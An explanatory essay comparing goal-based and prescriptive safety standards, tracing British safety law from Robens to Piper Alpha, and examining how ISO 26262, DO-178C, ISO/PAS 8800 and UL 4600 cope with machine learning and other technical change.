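# Goal-based and prescriptive safety standards under technical change

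## Two ways to write a safety requirement

A safety standard sets out what the developers of a hazardous product should do, or be able to show, before other people rely on it. Such standards exist for cars, aircraft software, oil platforms and buildings, and more recently for AI systems. For nearly every clause, standards writers must choose between naming the method a developer must use and naming only the result the developer must reach. The choice affects how long the clause stays useful as engineering methods change, and how easily an outside reviewer can check compliance.

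Penny, Eaton and colleagues (2001), in *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation*, illustrate the difference between goal-based and prescriptive requirements with a cliff. A regulator can order the owner to prevent people from falling over the edge, or to install a one-metre rail there. Under the first order, the owner might build a rail, move the path inland or post a guard, and must then persuade the regulator that the chosen measure works. Under the second, the owner has to put up a rail, and the inspector only has to measure it.

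A prescriptive requirement, such as an order to install a rail, names the method, process or design feature that the developer must use. A goal-based requirement, such as an order to prevent falls, states what the developer must achieve or show and lets the developer choose the method.

### Means, ends and the size of the problem

The two labels fit the cliff example well enough but fit real rules less well. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a US study of industries such as pipelines and offshore oil, was meant to compare "prescriptive" with "performance-based" regulation. It found that people used both labels inconsistently, so it replaced them with a grid. One axis separates rules that require an action (a means) from rules that require a result (an end). The other separates rules aimed at one contributor to the danger (micro) from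 rules aimed at the overall danger (macro). The table gives one of the study's examples of each type, with a version for the cliff.

| | Means: an action | Ends: a result |
|---|---|---|
| One hazard (micro) | Install a particular type of valve. At the cliff: install a one-metre rail. | Limit sulfur dioxide emissions to a certain level. At the cliff: let nobody fall over the edge. |
| Overall risk (macro) | Establish and carry out a safety management programme. At the cliff: study every danger on the site, write a plan to control them and keep it current. | Keep the workplace free from recognised hazards. At the cliff: let no visitor come to harm anywhere on the site. |

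Management programmes, the macro-means type, cause most of the confusion. People tend to call these rules performance-based because they give firms wide freedom over equipment and procedures. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, the chapter that sets out the grid, also classes "goal-based regulation" and "safety case regulation" as macro-means. It does so because a firm under such a rule must analyse its risks and plan for them, and may not substitute another activity, but does not have to demonstrate fewer accidents. These rules, the committee wrote, "literally tell firms how to manage themselves".

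Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, drew a similar distinction in a lecture, *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996). He said that every legal requirement is prescriptive by nature, and that the useful distinction is whether the law specifies the steps an employer must take to identify hazards and assess risks, or the precautions themselves.

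So a typical goal-based safety rule leaves the engineering open but prescribes a duty to analyse and justify. This gives some reason to expect the rule to last, since a new engineering technique does not remove the duty to justify using it. It is less obvious that the justifications will be good.

The committee expected each of the four types of rule in the grid to have drawbacks. An inspector can easily verify a specified valve, but the firm must keep using it even if a better one comes along. An emissions limit leaves the firm free to choose its technology, but measuring the emissions may be expensive or unreliable. A management duty requires a regulator with enough expertise to judge each firm's own plan, and small firms may have to hire people to write one. Liability for harm is a weak deterrent when a firm doesn't believe an accident will happen, or knows that bankruptcy will limit what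 it has to pay. These are expectations more than findings. The committee itself complained that such claims are too often anecdotal and that systematic research is lacking.

### From Robens to Piper Alpha

British safety law developed in response to individual accidents. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine at Hartley Colliery broke and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later, Cullen recounts, Parliament required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. This rule was highly prescriptive, but it didn't depend on a particular kind of pump, so little in it could go out of date. Other rules did go out of date. A commentary on the Factories Act published in 1878 described "a perfect chaos of regulations", each with a purpose that no longer applied to most of the trades.

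Almost a century later, the government asked a committee under Lord Robens, then chairman of the National Coal Board, to review the whole system. According to *Reflections on Robens* (Ashton, 2022), the committee counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 subordinate instruments in its 1972 report. New regulations under two of the main Acts had recently taken an average of five years to get from first draft to law, and one had taken fifteen. Because technology was changing faster and old rules were hard to amend, the committee called keeping this body of law up to date "an endless and increasingly hopeless task".

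The committee also observed that in five out of every six accidents reported under the Factories Act, nobody had broken a specific regulation. It took this as a sign that the law concentrated too much on physical safeguards and neglected training and organisation. Another possible explanation is that the specific rules were preventing many of the accidents they covered.

Robens recommended that regulations should, where practicable, state objectives and leave the detail to codes of practice and voluntary standards. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 followed much of this plan. It placed general duties on employers, supported by approved codes of practice. In a criminal case, an employer who departed from a code is presumed guilty unless it proves that it complied in some other way. The Trades Union Congress at first opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care,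 but later joined the employers' federation in pressing for quick legislation.

The second inquiry followed the explosions and fires that destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, in July 1988 and killed 167 people. According to Vielvoye's (1990) report in the Oil & Gas Journal, Cullen concluded that many offshore rules imposed solutions rather than objectives, had fallen behind the technology, and risked making operators put compliance ahead of wider safety. He wanted the main regulations to set objectives, with detailed measures kept in some areas. Regulations in 1992 required each operator to submit a written safety case, which the regulator had to accept before the installation could lawfully operate. An operator that fails to follow the procedures in its safety case can face prosecution.

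Piper Alpha is weaker evidence against prescription than this sequence might suggest. Cullen traced the likely cause to night-shift workers who restarted a pump without knowing that a safety valve was missing from its relief line, after failures in the shift handover and the permit system for maintenance work. He also judged the government's inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. He did fault the regime's outdated rules, but a modern rulebook with the same inspections might have done no better.

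Penny and colleagues drew on both inquiries to identify three faults in prescriptive rules. First, a provider that has carried out the mandated actions has met its legal duty, so if an accident follows, the blame falls on the rules and the regulator who set them. Second, the rules are based on past experience, so they can be inappropriate for a new kind of design or even create dangers. Third, they encode the best practice of the time of writing, so they become deficient as practice moves on and may eventually stop providers from adopting better methods.

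This last fault, the freezing of best practice, most directly affects how long a standard stays valid. Penny and colleagues base the criticism on regulatory experience and offer no data. Two of the four worked at the UK Civil Aviation Authority, which was then drafting SW01, a goal-based rule for air traffic software. The other two worked at Adelard, a consultancy that sells tools for building safety arguments. They also acknowledge difficulties with the goal-based approach. UK defence standards already required safety arguments, and some contractors had struggled to produce reasonable ones because safety expertise was scarce, because they treated safety as something to add after the design, or because they had not kept the records they needed.

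Freezing methods in a standard does little harm in fields where the methods are stable and backed by long experience. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra of Adelard agree in *The future of goal-based assurance cases* that compliance with accepted practice worked well as a justification in stable environments, and they recommend explicit goals for fast-moving technologies.

### One claim, its argument and its evidence

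A developer who can choose any method has to show that the chosen one works, usually with a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Bishop and colleagues build safety cases from claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two.

For example, an industrial plant might have to shut down when it overheats. One small claim in its safety case could be that the protection system sends the shutdown signal whenever any two temperature sensors read above the limit. The evidence could be a log of tests in which engineers fed the system readings above and below the limit and recorded its output. The argument is the set of reasons why the log supports the claim, which might be that the tests covered every pair of sensors, included readings just above and just below the limit, and used the same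 software version that the plant will run.

A reviewer can challenge this argument in several places. The log may be incomplete. The tests may never have included a broken sensor, which would leave a gap in the argument even though the log is accurate. The limit may be too high, in which case the plant is unsafe even though the claim is true.

The engineers could also support the same claim by analysing the parts, checking how accurate each input is and what state it goes into when it fails. If the plant later replaces its sensors with a new type, the old test log may be worthless, but the claim can stay as it is and the engineers can gather new evidence for it. Supporters of goal-based standards rely on this separation between claim and evidence when they say that such standards last longer.

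Other things being equal, Bishop and colleagues prefer deterministic arguments, such as a proof or an exhaustive test, to statistical ones, and statistical arguments to qualitative ones, such as compliance with a standard or the experience of the staff. Penny and colleagues argue that statistical testing stops being convincing at about 100,000 hours between failures, so a developer who claims that failures are rarer than that needs some other support.

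Whether writing a safety case makes a system safer is an open question. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins found very little serious research on whether the money and effort would do more good in some other safety activity. They do not conclude that safety cases fail, and they note that the same doubt applies to most safety work because its effects are so hard to measure.

### Three standards on the scale

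A standard usually comes from a professional or industry body and is voluntary unless a law, contract or regulator requires compliance. A regulation is binding, and breaking it has consequences. In an assessment, a reviewer compares a particular product and its documentation with a standard or regulation and gives a verdict. Auditability is the extent to which an independent reviewer can check conformity and reach the same verdict as another competent reviewer would.

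The two kinds of requirement can be combined. A goal-based regulation can accept compliance with a prescriptive standard as part of the evidence. Penny and colleagues recommend this, provided that the developer adds evidence about the product itself from testing, analysis or field use. An old process standard can therefore remain useful under a newer goal-based regulation.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, is nearest the prescriptive end. It is a process standard, consisting mainly of development activities, from hazard analysis to testing, and tables of recommended techniques graded by level of risk. Even so, developers may use a different technique if they give a rationale, and they must compile a safety case.

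DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software that aviation authorities accept as one way of showing compliance, falls between goal-based and prescriptive standards. It sets objectives for each level of criticality, and a developer may propose alternative methods of meeting them. But many of the objectives concern the development process and its records, and some are very specific. For example, tests of the most critical software must show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome. DO-178C also has no separate safety argument. Habli and colleagues treat its documents as an alternative to the safety case that leaves the argument implicit.

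UL 4600, a US standard for evaluating autonomous products such as driverless cars, is closest to the goal-based end. This claims-and-evidence standard requires a safety case and lists what the case must cover, but does not fix the vehicle's design or the test methods. It would still count as means-based on the National Academies' grid, because a developer who builds a safe vehicle without writing a safety case does not comply.

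### Three tests of survival

"This standard lasts longer" can mean that, after a technical change, the requirement's text is still in force, that it still applies to what people now build, or that it still separates safe systems from unsafe ones. It helps to consider these separately.

A rule that requires a rail along a cliff edge may no longer suit the site when conditions change, whereas a rule that requires the owner to prevent falls still applies. If visitors start cycling along the edge instead of walking, a rail that stops a walker may pitch a cyclist over the top, but an inspector applying the rail rule would still approve the cliff. If the owner encloses the viewpoint in glass, there is no open edge left, and the rail rule either stops applying or forces the owner to put up a pointless rail.

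Broad wording can also lose its force without anyone amending it. The Factories Act 1961 required employers to fence securely "every dangerous part of any machinery". Cullen describes how the courts narrowed this duty over a series of decisions, until "dangerous" covered only parts whose danger was reasonably foreseeable.

A safety requirement may stay up to date only because it rules out little. A 1995 offshore regulation requires the operator to "take appropriate measures" with a view to protecting people from fire and explosion. It is hard to imagine a platform design that would make this clause obsolete, because "appropriate" can apply to any design. For the same reason, an inspector could not tell from the clause alone which of two platforms was unsafe, and must also rely on the safety case, the guidance and their own judgement. Cullen recognised that specific wording makes breaches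 easier to detect and enforcement more consistent, but also brings a greater risk of rigidity and obsolescence.

A well-worded requirement also does little if nobody enforces it. Charles Woolfson, a critic of the offshore regime, wrote in Times Higher Education that the new safety culture was struggling to take root after the Cullen report because the trend was towards lifting burdens from business rather than making sure firms followed existing rules on safe working. If he was right, the offshore goals could have stayed in force on every platform while revealing little about which platforms were safe. It is easy to count the years a clause has gone without amendment, but the count shows only whether the text is still in force.

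## How a process rule goes out of date

To find out which rules still apply after a technical change, someone has to check each one against the new technology. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) did this for machine learning in cars in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*. They went through the ten parts of the 2011 edition of the road-vehicle standard, looking for areas where a component trained from data would need different treatment from one written by programmers. They found five areas, all in the part on hazard analysis or in Part 6, which covers software.

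### Seventy-five techniques and four risk levels

Part 6 follows the V model, a common plan for engineering projects. Developers work down one side of the V, from safety requirements to a software architecture and then to individual units of code. They work up the other side by testing each unit, then the assembled units, then the whole. The required rigor depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Engineers assign a level to each hazard, and every safety requirement derived from that hazard inherits it.

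For each phase, Part 6 has tables that mark each technique as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each level. In the table on handling software errors, graceful degradation (the system keeps running with fewer functions) is recommended at levels A and B and highly recommended at C and D. Independent parallel redundancy (separate channels do the same job side by side) has no recommendation at A or B, but is recommended at C and highly recommended at D.

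Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262 and sorted the 34 that concern single software units into three classes. The techniques that apply directly to neural networks are mostly black-box techniques, which use only inputs and outputs, such as testing at the boundary values of an input. Others need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues read through the code step by step, because nobody can read a neural network that way. The rest concern features of written code and have no counterpart in a trained model. For example, the rule against using one variable name for several purposes doesn't apply to a trained network because it has no variable names.

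The researchers classed about 40% of the 34 unit-level techniques as not applicable, and the share was similar among the recommended techniques alone. A significant part of the list still applied directly, including many highly recommended techniques. However, most of those were highly recommended at the lower risk levels, so the standard gave the least direct help where a failure would do the most harm.

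The 40% is a count of equally weighted techniques and doesn't measure how much safety was lost. It rests on the judgement of three people, although they published their data. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside single units connected by ordinary programmed software, which is the easiest case for the standard.

Salay and Czarnecki's longer follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), goes through Part 6 clause by clause. It counts 83 methods instead of 75, apparently because the earlier count left out eight coding guidelines. The unit-level total is still 34, and the comments on each group show where the losses are.

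| Unit-level techniques | Number | Salay and Czarnecki's assessment for trained components |
|---|---|---|
| Notations for describing a design | 4 | Engineers already use all four |
| Design principles for source code | 10 | Not applicable |
| Ways of verifying the design and code | 8 | Generally applicable, but most depend on people being able to interpret the model |
| Kinds of unit test | 5 | Four apply, some with changes; comparing a design model with the code does not |
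| Ways of deriving test cases | 4 | Applicable if a partial specification exists |
| Measures of how much code the tests exercise | 3 | Not directly applicable, though substitutes exist |

The ten design principles, such as limits on pointers and a ban on recursion, make up 29% of the unit-level list, so they probably account for most of the 40%. They go out of date easily because they are written for a particular kind of programming language.

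### What the techniques take for granted

Replacing obsolete coding rules would not be enough, because the V model itself depends on a complete specification. At every step down the V, developers check the more detailed design against the specification from the step above. This chain of checks lets them trace a line of code back to the hazard it guards against in the safety case. Spanfelner and colleagues pointed out in 2012 that functions such as recognising a pedestrian may have no complete specification. Defining a pedestrian as "two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, standing" leaves out a person in a wheelchair, while "less than eight feet tall" covers nearly every pedestrian but also dogs and dustbins.

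Developers of a trained component supply examples instead of a specification. Salay and colleagues argue that a training set cannot replace a specification, because it is finite and may under-represent rare, dangerous cases, whereas a specification also covers inputs that nobody has collected. Training does not verify the component either, because it fits the model to the same examples that would have to be used to check it.

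The testing rules fit trained classifiers badly for a related reason. One clause requires unit tests to demonstrate the specified functionality, and Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that any test failure is serious at every risk level. These classifiers normally get some test cases wrong. Engineers accept a very low failure rate in hardware because parts wear out at random, but the software rules make no such allowance, since they assume a programmer can fix every known bug.

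Salay and Czarnecki also estimated how much a missing specification costs, and how much it costs when people cannot interpret the component. For each risk level *a* they calculated

S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

and added up over all the methods *m* of one type, either verification or testing. C(m) is 1 if the method still works under the condition and 0 if it doesn't. R(m, a) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. A score of 1 means that developers lose nothing. Averaged over the four levels, a component that people can interpret but that has no specification scored 0.50 for verification and 0.52 for testing. A component with a specification that people cannot interpret scored 0.26 for verification and 0.97 for testing.

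A neural network that recognises pedestrians usually has both problems, which the researchers scored separately. A method that works when both are present must also work when only one is, so the combined score can be at most 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing. The researchers proposed rewriting the specification clause to ask for the strongest partial specification that developers can state, such as the height limit, together with written requirements for the data.

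The V model also relies on a stable division into parts. Part 6 asks for small components with one clear purpose each, so that an assessor can understand a complex system piece by piece. In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues trained an early end-to-end driving model, a single network that turned raw sensor data into steering commands without separate components for detecting lanes or planning a path. Salay and colleagues argue that the software unit "no longer exists" in such a system. Even if researchers found something inside the network that worked like a lane detector, retraining on slightly different data could rearrange it, so the developer would need new evidence about it after each retraining.

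"An Analysis of ISO 26262: Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software" recommends that the standard not encourage end-to-end learning, and its conclusion goes further, saying that the standard should allow machine learning only at the component level. The paper gives two safety reasons. Most system safety techniques require a system made of parts, and an end-to-end model can, in some cases, need exponentially more training data than a programmed architecture. But the main reason is that end-to-end learning conflicts with the standard's assumptions, which would be true even if end-to-end models turned out to be safer. Developers have since put such models into cars on public roads.

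The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 limits hazards to harm from malfunctioning behaviour, but a driver can be in danger without any malfunction, for example if they stop watching the road because the steering assistance works so well. Salay and colleagues therefore wanted a broader definition. A companion standard, ISO 21448, now covers performance limitations and foreseeable misuse. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki observed that its draft addressed these at the vehicle level and gave no software development requirements like those in Part 6 of ISO 26262.

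### Writing rules by intent

For the coding rules, Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard describe techniques by their intent and maturity instead of their details. For example, the ban on reusing variable names exists to prevent confusion that might hide bugs. A rule written by intent would call for "accepted clarity increasing" techniques and let the developer choose which to use.

One clause of Part 6 shows how a rule's goals might stay relevant after a change of technology while its prescribed methods do not. It lists eight properties that a unit's design should have, including simplicity, readability, robustness and testability, and gives the ten design principles as the way to achieve them. Salay and Czarnecki judged all eight properties relevant to trained components but the ten principles inapplicable.

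But they could not name accepted methods that would give a neural network those properties, and they called this a gap in safety assurance. In 2018 they wrote that most good practices in machine learning were not yet agreed on or written down. A rule that asks for accepted techniques would still apply to a neural network, but it would leave the developer with very little to choose from. The assessor's job would also be harder, because a software tool can find a reused variable name in seconds, while a person has to judge whether a technique makes a model clearer.

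### Three different failures

These examples mix together three failures that have different consequences.

The simplest way for a process rule to go out of date is to stop applying. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, mention rules against most backward branches, which are instructions that send a program back to an earlier point. Such a rule may have prevented errors in assembly language, but it does not apply to most high-level languages. A rule like this does little damage and is easy to notice. However, the problem it addressed may remain, with no rule to deal with it, as happened when the variable-name rule stopped applying but engineers still needed to understand what they had built.

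Developers can also comply with a rule that still applies without showing that the system is safe. Part 6 asks them to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, since an untested line may hide a bug. The code that runs a neural network is often a few loops of arithmetic, so a single test image can give almost full coverage, even though the behaviour that matters depends on millions of learned numbers. A network can also pass a test for the wrong reason. A pedestrian detector, for example, might rely on the average brightness of the image because brightness happened to go with pedestrians in the data. To catch this, Salay and Czarnecki proposed requiring developers to analyse why each test passed or failed.

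A rule that people still follow but that no longer works is the hardest kind of failure to detect, because all the compliance records are in order. It is also hard to prove, because nobody measured what many rules originally achieved. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, found little compelling evidence that software safety standards, taken as a whole, work. Opinions differ even about the demanding test-coverage rule for the most critical aircraft software, and there is little public data on it. Graydon and Holloway warn that unless people know why a standard works, small changes in practice could disrupt whatever has been keeping systems safe.

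A process rule can block a better method. Part 6 of ISO 26262 favours languages such as C and Java, which makes it hard to accept functional and logic programming, although both are mature alternatives. Insisting on a complete specification could rule out trained components for recognising pedestrians, a task that may be impossible without them. The standard lets developers justify a different technique, so in practice the rule often adds cost and delay instead of forbidding the method outright.

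Salay and Czarnecki proposed a "decision gate" at the start of each project, which would require developers to use ordinary code instead of machine learning wherever it could acceptably meet a safety requirement. For example, ordinary code would detect an obstacle within ten metres, while a trained model could be used to detect a pedestrian. This was a sensible precaution in 2018, but the proposed wording would still require ordinary code if trained components later became the safer choice for the same job.

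All of these rules are still in force, but each fails one of the other two tests of survival. A rule against backward branches no longer applies. The coverage rule still applies, but it no longer separates safe systems from unsafe ones because it lets unsafe ones through. A blocking rule also fails to separate them, because it turns away systems that may be safe.

### Aviation's supplements

DO-178C keeps most of the core text of the previous edition, DO-178B, and covers new techniques in separate supplements. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, recounts the history. DO-178B came out in December 1992. In December 2004, RTCA, the US body that publishes the guidance, and its European counterpart approved a committee to update it. The committee's terms of reference called for objectives independent of technology. They also called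 for compatibility with DO-178B, unless that would prevent the new edition from dealing with current practice. The committee finished in November 2011, and regulators recognised the result in 2013.

The committee wrote a separate document on qualifying software tools and three supplements on techniques. DO-331 covers model-based development, in which engineers work from models of the software; DO-332 covers object-oriented programming; and DO-333 covers formal methods, which use mathematical notation and proof. According to RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training*, the supplements add, modify or delete content in the core guidance for a specific technology. In Europe, EASA tells applicants who use DO-178C to also satisfy the objectives of any supplement that applies, in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

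Holloway and Graydon examined what the supplements change by writing out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. At Level D, the least critical level that has any objectives, developers must show that the software's high-level requirements correctly reflect the requirements of the aircraft system. Developers support this claim by showing that the software requirements comply with the system's, that they are accurate and consistent, and that each one can be traced to its source.

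The formal methods supplement leaves all three points unchanged and adds reasons for believing them, such as the precision of a formal notation. The object-oriented supplement adds only some content to a results document, and Holloway and Graydon doubted that it matters to this argument. The model-based supplement makes a larger change by letting developers show accuracy and consistency by simulation instead of the traditional review. Developers who do this must also show that the simulation's cases, procedures and results are correct. Holloway and Graydon compared only this one argument, and only one of its three points for the model-based supplement, so the supplements may change more at higher levels of criticality.

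As far as their comparison goes, the objectives survived and the supplements changed what counts as evidence for them. This gives some support to the idea that goals outlast methods. But engineers who use any of these three techniques still start from written requirements. Salay and colleagues noted that aerospace standards also assume a complete specification, so aviation would face the same problem with a trained component as the car industry. None of the three supplements deals with that problem.

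Under DO-178C, a developer can propose an alternative method without waiting for the next supplement, but the certification authority has to agree to it. To get that agreement, the developer would want to show that the new method serves the same purpose as the old one, and that purpose may not be on record. Holloway and Graydon found several objectives where neither the guidance nor its supporting documents explained the reason for the objective. The committee broadly agreed that nearly all of the objectives were necessary, but agreed very little on why, and even less on why a given objective belonged to a given level. This is also an obstacle to Salay and colleagues' proposal, because a committee cannot easily rewrite its rules by intent if its members disagree about what the intent was.

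### The car industry's AI specification

ISO revised ISO 26262 in 2018, but machine learning still needed special treatment. An August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, has a section that tailors Part 6 of the 2018 edition to machine learning. ISO published the finished document that December, seven years after the Waterloo analysis.

In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, its specification for AI in road vehicles, ISO abandons the approach of ISO 26262 Part 6. It explains that because AI has so many uses and the state of the art moves so fast, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or product characteristics that would make the risk low enough. The document concentrates instead on principles for building an assurance argument for each project, which does the job of a safety case for the AI parts of the vehicle. The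 publisher of a leading process standard therefore moved towards the claims-and-evidence approach because its own method could not keep up.

The document also addresses several of the problems that Salay and colleagues found. It includes a causal model of how errors arise in AI systems, a method for deriving safety requirements under uncertainty, and a life cycle for datasets that runs from requirements through verification to maintenance. Developers have to re-evaluate the assurance argument periodically after release, and the document covers retraining and re-approval, which implies that evidence about a trained model expires. An informative annex, which offers guidance but sets no requirements, describes how to identify software units inside a neural network.

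*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the new life cycle as iterative but still based on the V model. The cycle starts with the assurance argument and the safety requirements, then moves on to data and model development. ISO 26262 stays in force alongside it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) is a case study of a model that estimates a battery's state of charge. The first step in the study was to decide which parts of ISO 26262 still applied and which needed tailoring through ISO/PAS 8800.

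The assumption about separate parts has also partly survived. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) credits ISO/PAS 8800 with shifting attention from the code to the data and tools. But it objects that developers using the document must already have broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. The paper argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under limited conditions and a person takes over on request. If that is right, the specification explains how to meet a target for the AI component but relies on other standards for the hardest step, finding the right target, and those standards don't provide it.

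The specification may also be going out of date. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds that the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 are incomplete for large language models in cars. ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, which means getting a model to act on the values people intend. The paper also works through an example in which latency, the delay before a model responds, affects steering. It describes one of the proposed solutions as untested in safety-critical settings. A developer could still be asked to address both value alignment and latency under the general duty to make an assurance argument, so these problems show gaps in the guidance more than in the duty.

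ISO had tried to limit this kind of ageing by covering the principles of well-understood types of machine learning and leaving out the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. Even so, ISO marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026, less than fourteen months after publishing it. The early date is only weak evidence of failure, because ISO uses this type of document for provisional specifications that it may later develop into full standards.

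### How long a text spends out of date

How up to date a standard is depends on how often technical changes invalidate it and how long each correction takes. The calculation below illustrates this with hypothetical inputs.

Suppose that invalidating changes arrive at random and independently, at a constant average rate of L a year. Suppose also that the committee starts work on each change as soon as it arrives and needs R years to bring a correction into force. The text then always reflects technology as it stood R years earlier, and it is out of date if at least one invalidating change has arrived in the past R years. The chance that none has arrived is exp(-L × R), so the text is out of date for a share 1 - exp(-L × R) of the time.

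| Invalidating changes per year (L) | Years per revision (R) | Share of time out of date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 99% |
| 1 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.05 (one in twenty years) | 5 | 22% |

Only the product of L and R matters. A detailed rule that one change in four years invalidates, and that a committee can revise within a year, does exactly as well as the durable rule in the last row. With a five-year revision, a text stays current 90% of the time only if its wording is durable enough that an invalidating change comes about once in 47 years. The DO-178C committee took almost seven years from approval to completion, and at that speed the out-of-date share in the last row rises from 22% to about 30%.

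Committees usually work on one revision at a time. For one change a year and a one-year revision, the share falls from 63% to 50% if the committee can include every change that arrives during drafting. It rises to 73% if the committee fixes the scope at the start and begins the next revision only after publishing. The share in the last row changes less, to 20% in the first case and 24% in the second.

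The model also treats a standard as either current or out of date, although about 60% of the unit-level techniques in Part 6 still applied to trained components, at least after adaptation. Much of a process standard could still be useful even if the standard is out of date 99% of the time by this definition, particularly if developers can justify alternatives to the rest.

The case for goals depends on the difference between a rate of 1 and a rate of 0.05. The calculation assumes this difference, but whether fewer changes invalidate a goal is disputed. The history of ISO 26262 gives some evidence both ways. Its eight design properties still made sense for trained components even though its ten design principles no longer applied. But machine learning undermined the requirement to check a component against its full specification, which names no programming language or tool and could easily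 have been mistaken for a lasting goal in 2011. Machine learning also undermined the definition of a hazard.

Even if a safety goal rarely goes out of date, the methods used to meet it go out of date as quickly as they would under a process standard. If engineering practice changes every year, somebody has to work out every year which evidence still counts. A committee does this once for everyone under a process standard, though late, whereas under a goal-based standard each developer has to do it for its own product, and each reviewer has to be able to tell whether the developer got it right.

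## How UL 4600 turns a safety goal into something to be shown

UL 4600 lets each developer decide which evidence to gather but fixes the subjects that the evidence must cover. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a US non-profit that writes standards, published the first edition in April 2020. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* (2020) traces the project to an event held two years earlier, a month after a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona.

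Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who was the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, told the magazine that UL was standardising the safety case, not the product. People who know UL from the safety marks on appliances might instead expect a list of tests. The safety case covers the "item", UL's term for the vehicle and everything else its safety depends on, such as infrastructure, support services and maintenance.

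### One clause, from claim to assessment

The core of the standard is the numbered clauses in chapters 5 to 17. Each states a requirement and then lists prompts, which are points for the safety case to address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists five categories of prompt: mandatory, required, highly recommended, recommended and pitfall. The first four run from strongest to weakest, and a pitfall is a known mistake to avoid. Koopman describes the prompts as "Did you think of that?" questions. They cover cases such as lightning striking a moving vehicle and black tyre marks on a freshly paved black road.

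Clause 8.4.1 covers perception, the part of a driving system that turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) into a list of the objects around the vehicle. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the clause as it stood in the December 2019 voting draft, which UL (2019) released for personal use. The first edition kept the vast majority of the draft's content.

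The developer must claim that perception performs acceptably and support the claim with at least the false negative rate and the false positive rate. A false negative is a real object that the system misses, and a false positive is an object it reports that isn't there. Either rate alone would be easy to game. A detector that reported a pedestrian in every image would never miss one, but it would keep the vehicle from making progress.

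So the clause prescribes what to measure, but not what value to reach or how to reach it. In the argument, the developer has to explain why its own two numbers are good enough. A miss rate means little without that explanation. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), a post on a blog about autonomous-vehicle safety, gives the example of a camera that misses 1% of objects. Whether that is good enough depends on what the other sensors detect and where the vehicle drives.

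The perception claim is also only part of a larger claim. In slides from Koopman (2021), the claim that a system avoids pedestrians rests on three smaller claims: that the system detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around the ones it detects, and stops if it can't manoeuvre. Each has its own evidence from tests, analysis or simulation. The false negative rate supports the claim about detection but not the one about stopping.

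The safety case then goes through two reviews, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a member of the standard's voting panel. Experts from the development team assess the technical substance, and an independent assessor, who may work for the same company, mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. For clause 8.4.1, the assessor would look for the claim, both error rates, the test records behind them and an answer to each prompt.

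### Leaving a prompt out

Koopman has tried to reassure companies alarmed by the 281 pages of the first edition that they only have to do "the stuff that matters". Under the scope of the 2023 edition (UL, 2023), though, a developer must consider every prompt and argue that the risk is acceptable in spite of it. The vehicle doesn't have to cope with every situation on the list. A developer can exclude a situation from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is meant to drive, but must then argue that the exclusion does not itself create an unacceptable risk.

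UL illustrates this with snow. A developer may decide that its vehicle won't drive in snow, but unexpected snow can still fall during a trip. The safety case therefore has to show that the vehicle can end the trip, perhaps by stopping in its lane. That stop is also a hazard, so the developer needs evidence that snow is rare enough in the town where the vehicle operates for the occasional stop to be an acceptable risk.

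Under a prescriptive rule, a developer whose vehicle never drives in snow could mark the snow clause "not applicable". Under UL 4600, the developer has to support the same decision with an argument and weather records. The extra work is useful if the developer had forgotten about unforecast snow, but wasted if the town has never had any.

Answering every prompt doesn't guarantee a complete safety case. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and says design teams are expected to add points of their own. An assessor who checked only the listed prompts would be using them as a prescriptive checklist and could miss a hazard the panel hadn't thought of.

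### What UL 4600 leaves open

UL states that UL 4600 does not define pass/fail criteria for safety, set acceptable levels of risk or require any particular technology. The standard also has no benchmarks for road-testing prototypes and no rules on the ethics of releasing a product. It does not cover supervision by a human driver. For example, it covers a fully autonomous vehicle wrongly trying to hand control to a passenger with three seconds' warning, but not whether three seconds is enough.

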